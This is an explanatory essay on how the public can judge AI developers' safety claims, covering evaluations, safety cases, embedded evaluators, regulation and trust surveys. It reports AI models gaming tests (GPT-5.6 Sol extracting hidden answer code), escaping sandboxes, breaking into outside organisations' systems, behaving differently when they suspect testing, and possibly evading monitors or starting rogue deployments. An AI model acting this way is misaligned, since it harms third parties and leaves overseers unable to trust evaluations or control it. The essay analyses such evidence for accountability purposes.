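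If a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and testers would find that ability 60% of the time if it were there, then finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. A second, independent team that also found nothing would lower it to 14%, but a team that used the same prompts and tools would lower it much less. Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried and whether the same effort has uncovered abilities in other models.

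Testers cannot responsibly let a model help build a real weapon, so they test for the most dangerous abilities with harmless stand-in tasks and have to judge how closely these resemble real ones. Small choices in a test can also change the result. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic warned developers about this and gave the example of choosing between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

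### What outsiders can see of the safeguards

Users can try to bypass a model's safeguards, and a single researcher who succeeds can refute a claim that they are reliable. But users can't see how much misuse the safeguards miss. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. Users will notice the drop in refusals, but it could mean either fewer false alarms or more missed misuse.

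Anthropic has published figures on a monitoring system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, on the model Fable 5 the system catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures compare two of the company's own filters, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both miss.

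A developer can also overlook a fault in its own safeguards. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The company then revised its past assessment of the risk that Claude would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. Until then, outsiders could not tell that the earlier assessment was too favourable.

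### When a model recognises a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million of its diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Researchers in West Virginia had exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers reward good behaviour in training, and a model that can detect when it is being observed could earn the same rewards by behaving well only while observed as it would by always behaving well.

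Anthropic tested its recent models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real behaviour harder to predict.

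If Mythos 5.2 behaved no better than Mythos 5 when it believed a situation was real, and never escaped when it suspected a test, it would have to recognise 92% of the scenarios as tests to bring the escape rate down from 39% to 3.1%. This is an extreme assumption, and it is harder to accept because Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same escape rate, 3.3%, although it expressed suspicion less often. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the comparison isn't conclusive because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

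Researchers can make tests more realistic, or examine a model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised that it is being tested. They can also study records of how the model behaves in real use, but the developer holds most of those.

### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, contains judgments on weapons, the pace of AI research and misalignment, which is model behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend.

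Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but could not help enough with novel ones to reach the level it calls CB-2. It based this on tests in which the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with extra biological safeguards, so it was also claiming that safeguards are enough to contain the model's ability to help with known weapons.

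The card for Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it is to tell when a model has reached CB-2. Teams of experts worked with the model on stand-in research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but asked what result would have changed the company's mind. Unless Anthropic states this beforehand, even a specialist can't say what would refute its judgment.

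Developers worry that AI could speed up AI research so much that new models arrive faster than anyone can make them safe. Anthropic stated in the Opus 5.5 card that its measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and that outside testing was consistent with this.

METR (2026) did that testing without pay. Its staff had access to the model for 10 business days and tried it on five tasks. They did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify whether Anthropic had stayed within its own thresholds. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Someone who read only that outsiders had tested the model could easily have assumed they had checked much more.

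METR later studied the pace of research with far more access, but it reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the published result was that scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

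If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, then AI alone made progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore fairly say that it had not measured a doubling due to AI, but it couldn't rule one out, because the upper end of the range gives 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.4. Readers can easily take "Our measures do not show a doubling" to mean that no doubling occurred, just as they can take an adviser's "no proof of harm" to mean that something is harmless.

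In the system card for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic estimated the acceleration of research at 1.88 times, and 32 of its 100 recalculations gave a doubling or more. It still judged that the model's use inside the company did not double the pace of research. Mowshowitz disputes this and quotes an investor filing, updated the next day, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Anthropic's policy covers acceleration that it either observes or expects, and the company said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models. The two statements therefore don't technically conflict, but someone who read only the system card would have had a more reassuring picture than an investor who read the filing.

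METR also examined the company's earlier judgments about this risk in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and spoke at the Senate briefing in September, went further. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

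Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment to be low. Part of the evidence is an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). However, a misaligned model could also do well on such an audit if it recognised the simulations. The UN's climate panel attaches numbers to its terms for likelihood, but Anthropic gives none for "low", so readers can't tell whether it means one chance in 100 or one in a million.

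### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Specialists can also get very different results from the same test, depending on how they score it. METR gives models over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts:

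| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose that a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if testers discard those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The best rule depends on the question. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what a model could do if it ignored the rules has more reason to count it as success, since finding a loophole takes skill, although exploiting one doesn't prove that the model could have done the real task.

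METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, mainly because of OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend in AI abilities. Using other evidence this way is sensible, but it means non-specialists have to rely on METR's judgment rather than a measurement. A newspaper that printed only "11.3 hours" would have made the finding look much firmer than it was.

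METR also found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also catch worse behaviour. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. These views are consistent because whether the monitoring works and whether the model behaves well are separate questions. Detected misbehaviour is evidence that the monitoring works, but also that the model isn't well behaved. When the monitoring finds nothing, it is unclear whether the model behaved well or avoided detection, unless someone has tested the monitoring by other means, such as planting faults for it to find.

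### Who found the break-ins of July 2026

About two weeks after METR published this, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage of it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

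METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use. The attack came from a cybersecurity test instead, so it doesn't directly refute METR's reasoning. But it shows that good monitoring in one part of a company is weak evidence of good monitoring in the rest.

Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's announcement of its accident prompted it to do so. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments involving an outside supplier and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April.

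Six days before that disclosure, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had referred to the company's assessment that the model Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". The review had begun only after 21 July, so the card's writers may not have known about the breaches. But the evidence was already in the company's records, which nobody had searched properly, so the lack of known incidents was weak support for "very low".

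Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" in the August Risk Report. It said in its 1 September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. By Anderson's test, revising a judgment in response to evidence counts in the company's favour. But non-specialists also have reason to give less weight to the next "very low", unless the company explains how it would have found out if that assessment was wrong.

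### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A developer can also promise what it will do if it can't make a model safe. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe.

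This argument is reasonable but incomplete. If three companies are about to build the same thing, a pause by one may do little to delay it. But outsiders could have learned something useful from the old pledge, because a company that expected never to meet the standard would have been reluctant to make it. The new condition is much harder to check, because an outsider would have to know how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends partly on models that it and its rivals have not released.

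The change also shows how little a voluntary promise binds a company that can rewrite it. People who had trusted Anthropic partly because of the pledge had reason to feel let down, in Baier's sense, even if they accepted the argument for dropping it. Anthropic could still choose to delay a model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing a new model to strengthen its security, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*. The company would also wait at least two weeks after training a model before using it to help train the next one.

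### Whether warnings are marketing

Warnings like those at the UN can also serve as advertising, and some people suspect this is their main purpose. Amodei's call for the industry to slow down required little of Anthropic by itself, and METR estimates that the company's models improved nearly twice as fast that autumn as they had before. This doesn't prove he was insincere, because he was asking companies to slow down together, but a company that wanted only good publicity might have made the same speech.

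Giving up revenue is better evidence that a developer cares about safety than issuing a public warning. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Suppose a developer that cares about safety would issue a public warning 90% of the time, and one that cares only about sales would do so 80% of the time. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If the first would shelve a profitable model 50% of the time and the second 10%, shelving it has a likelihood ratio of 5.

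The real ratio for GPT-6.1 Astra is probably lower than this, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its authority, and another break-in after the one at Hugging Face would have been expensive. Even so, holding back a finished model while competitors release theirs takes some willingness to lose money, and the view that such warnings are only marketing doesn't explain that decision well.

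Anthropic's delay in November is harder to interpret. The company said it had used its own models to search its systems for security flaws, and had found and fixed more than 18,000. Publishing that number is embarrassing for the company, but it also advertises how well its models find flaws.

Companies also have a legal reason to disclose risks when they sell shares, because investors can sue over what a company leaves out. Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху* reports that Anthropic's warnings to investors include break-ins by four of its models. An admission that something did go wrong is better evidence of candour than a long list of possible risks, which is weak evidence because lawyers recommend one to almost every company.

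A disclosure that hurts a company is mainly evidence that the company is honest about the matter disclosed. It doesn't show that the company would notice the next problem. Anthropic's disclosure of its three breaches gave people a reason to trust its integrity more and its monitoring less. Disclosures also can't show how many incidents companies have kept quiet about or never discovered.

### What a safety case would add

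In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain began requiring the operator of each offshore platform to write a safety case and have a regulator accept it. A safety case starts with the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The system cards that AI developers publish report many test results, but readers often have to work out how those results support a judgment such as "low" risk.

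The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight main claims. These include claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern whether the company could limit the harm if its models were misaligned. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

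This layout helps readers see what a new fact affects. If a model starts recognising more tests as tests, the evidence that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment becomes weaker, but the security of Anthropic's computers is unaffected. The layout also shows how far the conclusion depends on each claim. A conclusion that needed eight independent claims to be true, each with a 95% chance, would have only a 66% chance of holding. Anthropic's argument should be stronger than this because some of its claims are backups for others, but readers can judge that only if they can see which ones.

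Anthropic updates the argument by stating what has changed with each new model. For Mythos 5.2, it accepted that some claims had weakened but concluded that the overall judgment still held. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, but he worried that a company could dismiss small changes one at a time until the original argument no longer worked. One remedy would be to write down in advance which results would make the company withdraw the argument, and to periodically rebuild it from scratch.

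A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and broke up, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 an independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the plane's safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying. They had seen their job as documenting that safety, and nobody had seriously tried to prove them wrong.

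An outside reader can attempt this if the developer allows it. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, and METR (2026) updated that review in May, anticipating changes to the company's text. The August report includes a review by Claude, which is useful for catching gaps but is not independent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

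## Who checks AI developers and whom the public believes

METR did review two parts of that August report, one in October and the other in November. It could do so because Anthropic let METR's staff see unpublished evidence. Most outside checking of AI developers depends on an invitation like this, so the developer decides who checks its work and how much they see.

### Who pays the checkers

The companies that METR assesses don't pay it, whereas the factories in Gujarat hired their own auditors. METR is funded mainly by donations, including from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, and accepts no money from AI companies or employees of frontier developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update. It accepts free use of the companies' models for its research. Developers' main leverage over METR is access, because a company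 that dislikes a review can decline to invite METR back.

In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's judgment about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought readers could learn little about the overall risk from the survey, partly because its sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This is some evidence that METR can criticize a developer without losing access, though outsiders can't tell whether it has softened other findings.

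METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence it had not published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers of both documents would still have had to take that evidence on trust.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers fund it. It tests models before their release, but only when developers agree, and it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. It is also one of METR's donors, so agreement between the two about a model is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations.

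Anthropic also pays some of its checkers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. The fee is probably a small part of Accenture's income, but Accenture has a second reason to be lenient, because a bad report could hurt a product it helps sell. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

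### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same at his company. The companies then had to settle what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

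Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it uses evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, as some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can look at that material and report their conclusions. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the much narrower task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.

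OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people to find out whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training.

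| Checker | Developer | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
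| Transluce | OpenAI | Selected models, and OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Each developer chose its own checker, and none of these checkers can stop a release. A checker that finds a problem can tell the company and, within the limits in the table, the public.

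Goodfire looks the least independent. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Even so, a firm has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might one day buy it.

### Why the right to mention a redaction matters

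METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms affect how much readers can trust a report that finds no problems.

Suppose a checker has a 60% chance of finding a serious problem if one exists, and never raises a false alarm. A clean report is then certain if the developer has no serious problem and 40% likely if it does, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the developer can secretly remove half of all bad findings, a developer with a serious problem has a 40% + 30% = 70% chance of a clean report, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. If the checker can announce every removal, the ratio for a clean report with no announcement returns to 2.5.

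An announcement that the developer removed something is harder to interpret. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, so readers can't assume the missing passage was damaging, but they know to ask about it.

### Talking to employees

A checker who sees only the files a developer hands over may not know what else to ask for, but employees can tell them. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. OpenAI has approved a list of people Apollo may talk to. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, adds that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal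 messages.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence for it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct, but even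 if OpenAI's is, an employee who hears both might decide that talking to an evaluator is too risky.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman promised access like an employee's. If that means what it normally would, OpenAI's arrangements fall well short, because an ordinary employee can usually choose which colleagues to talk to and read the company's messages. thezvi also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual members of each team. The magazine discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

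OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's protocols, which also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week project with a longer one, with broader access, in early 2027. Whether that project happens will be a better test of OpenAI's promise to deepen these relationships than the pilots are.

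Developers also have a legitimate reason to limit outsiders' access, because each additional login gives attackers another possible way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

A narrow project can still find something important. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The two had a precise question and enough time to answer it, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, these investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the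 agents' results were often wrong or overconfident.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR broad access for its first Frontier Risk Report, letting it test their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide what unpublished evidence METR disclosed but could not edit its conclusions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing. The four competitors had allowed METR to publish a conclusion that reflected badly on them, though readers learned less about which company had the worst problem.

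### What the law requires

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to CNBC, it asks companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording doesn't specify how much the auditor sees or whether it can publish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its pilots as supporting its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds it plausible that the pilots meet those commitments, even though they don't meet Altman's promise. If so, the accord commits companies to much less than Altman promised.

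Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, had earlier described the Commission's AI Office as the first regulator that would have binding powers over the most advanced AI. The Commission can demand documents and test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, without the company's invitation. It can also require the company to withdraw the model from the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are useful only if the Commission has people who know what to look for, and METR has a small contract to advise it on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Because so few specialists are available, a regulator may miss the same problems as the companies' own evaluators.

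In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. A yearly audit is harder to drop than a pilot. A register could help people check whether an auditor is qualified and help the state exclude bad ones. But similar measures in Gujarat did not keep auditors honest while factories chose and paid them. The value of the American measures will depend heavily on who picks the auditor and whether anyone repeats some of the work.

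Assigning auditors at random would be difficult because there are so few of them. If only four organisations can assess a frontier model and two of them do business with its developer, only two are left to choose from. More funding could increase the number of auditors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable way to fund their work. Developers could pay into a common pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, so that no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing one company.

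UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The access may be similar, but a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors, and their agency can order it to make changes. Even with that power, supervisors who had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses did not make it fix them before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank then had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. METR has less power than those supervisors had, so a serious finding would matter only if Anthropic, its customers or a government acted on it.

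Courts can also force a company to produce evidence. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest the allegations, but the state's lawyers can ask a judge to order it to hand over records that it would not show an evaluator. However, a lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong.

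### Whom people trust to make decisions about AI

In the largest recent survey of American opinion on these questions, run by Anthropic, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 19% trusted state and local government, 20% trusted the federal government, 20% trusted international bodies, and 43% trusted independent experts.

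The percentages include people who answered "don't know", so the other 85% do not necessarily distrust AI companies. The result is still unflattering to Anthropic, which paid for it, so deliberate bias against AI companies is unlikely. But Anthropic had an interest in a high figure for independent experts, because it was already proposing compulsory independent testing.

The gap between 15% and 43% is more informative than either number alone, because the same people answered about both groups in the same survey. Comparing surveys with different questions can be misleading. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February how much confidence they had in American companies to "develop and use" AI responsibly. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. A larger share, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.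 In Anthropic's survey, however, the federal government did slightly better than AI companies. Someone may trust companies to develop AI responsibly more than they trust the government to regulate it, and still not want companies to make the decisions.

The share of Americans who say they trust their government to regulate AI can depend on the survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites two surveys from spring 2025. In the first, by the polling firm Ipsos, 31% trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly. In the second, by Pew, 44% trusted it to do so effectively. The Ipsos survey covered 23,216 people in 30 countries, and the American figure was the lowest, far below the average of 54% and Singapore's 81%, so findings about Americans may not apply elsewhere.

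### How strongly people support outside checks

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, at its own expense. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported requiring independent review before release. When asked about rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves, 43% thought the main purpose was to benefit the companies, 9% thought it was to protect the public, 15% thought the two motives were equal, and 33% didn't know.

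The questions about disclosure and review didn't mention any drawbacks, and support might be lower if people had to accept a delay in return. An earlier Gallup survey did mention slower development. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup's question was different from Verasight's, but the result suggests that people don't support safety rules only when the drawbacks are left out. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to.

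Outside checks look less popular when people have to choose between measures. Anthropic asked people to pick up to three things that would best make AI serve humanity. Legal liability for harm came first with 47%, while 44% chose putting safety before growth and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Perhaps people like liability because they only have to trust the courts afterwards, rather than a company's promises or a checker's report beforehand.

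Opinion on regulation has changed little, at least up to July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A second report by the center put the share at 68% of 1,320 adults, most of them the same people, in June and July. The difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. The surveys could detect a large change of opinion, since opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between them. But the second survey can't show how people reacted to OpenAI's public statement that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, because it ended on 19 July, two days before the statement.

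### Whether an outside check makes people trust a developer

These surveys measure whether people want outside checks, not whether those checks would make them trust a developer more. Someone can demand an audit because they distrust a company, then suspect the auditor when they read that the company passed.

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people about AI systems with and without a label showing that an auditor had certified them. The label increased people's stated trust and their willingness to use the systems. However, people were responding to a description of a certificate and couldn't know whether an auditor would have deserved their confidence. In Slovic's nuclear study, students said their trust would rise most if local people could legally shut the plant down. None of the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI has that power, so their effect on trust may be smaller.

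Researchers could test this directly by telling randomly chosen groups about the same model and varying whether the developer chose the checker, whether the checker could publish freely, and what the checker found. Detecting a rise in trust from 15% to 20% would take about 900 people per group, so comparing two groups would need a survey only slightly larger than Verasight's.

Varying the finding would be especially useful, because a good check should raise trust in a developer when the result is good and lower it when the result is bad. If people trusted a developer more just because METR had an office there, whatever METR reported, developers would gain from inviting evaluators in and ignoring their findings. If people trusted a developer less after every report, even a good one, developers would have a reason to keep evaluators out.

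### Whether distrust of AI companies is reasonable

Some people blame AI leaders' warnings for the public's poor opinion of AI. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei rejected this and called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thought people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades and see AI as the latest way to take advantage of them. He doubted that advertising would help. He argued that saying AI will cure cancer now sounds like a cliché or a deception to most people, so companies would have to actually cure it.

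The surveys partly support Amodei's explanation. In Anthropic's survey, governments and international bodies were trusted almost as little as AI companies, as we would expect if trust had fallen generally. But almost three times as many people trusted independent experts as trusted AI companies. People seem to distinguish between those who want to sell or control AI and those they assume want neither. Amodei also has an interest in his explanation, because his company is less to blame for a decades-old crisis of trust than it would be for a recent one.

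A person could also have good reasons to distrust AI companies that are unrelated to the general mood. A developer profits from releasing a model, while much of the harm from a bad one would fall on other people. If it waits, its rivals may release theirs first. These incentives make a developer's assurance that its model is safe weak evidence, like the factory spokesman's, and people can discount it without thinking that anyone is lying.

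This reasoning applies to a company's reassurances, not to admissions against its interest, such as OpenAI's about the Hugging Face break-in. Developers also have some reasons to be careful, since an accident can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. The surveys don't show how many people distrust AI companies because of such reasoning and how many simply dislike large companies.

Amodei's remedy would also address only part of the problem. Curing a disease would show that a company's models are useful, and perhaps that the company wants to do good. It would be much weaker evidence that the company's test environments are secure or that its next model will follow instructions. People who worry about those things need evidence about them from someone the company didn't choose, or who is at least free to publish a bad result.
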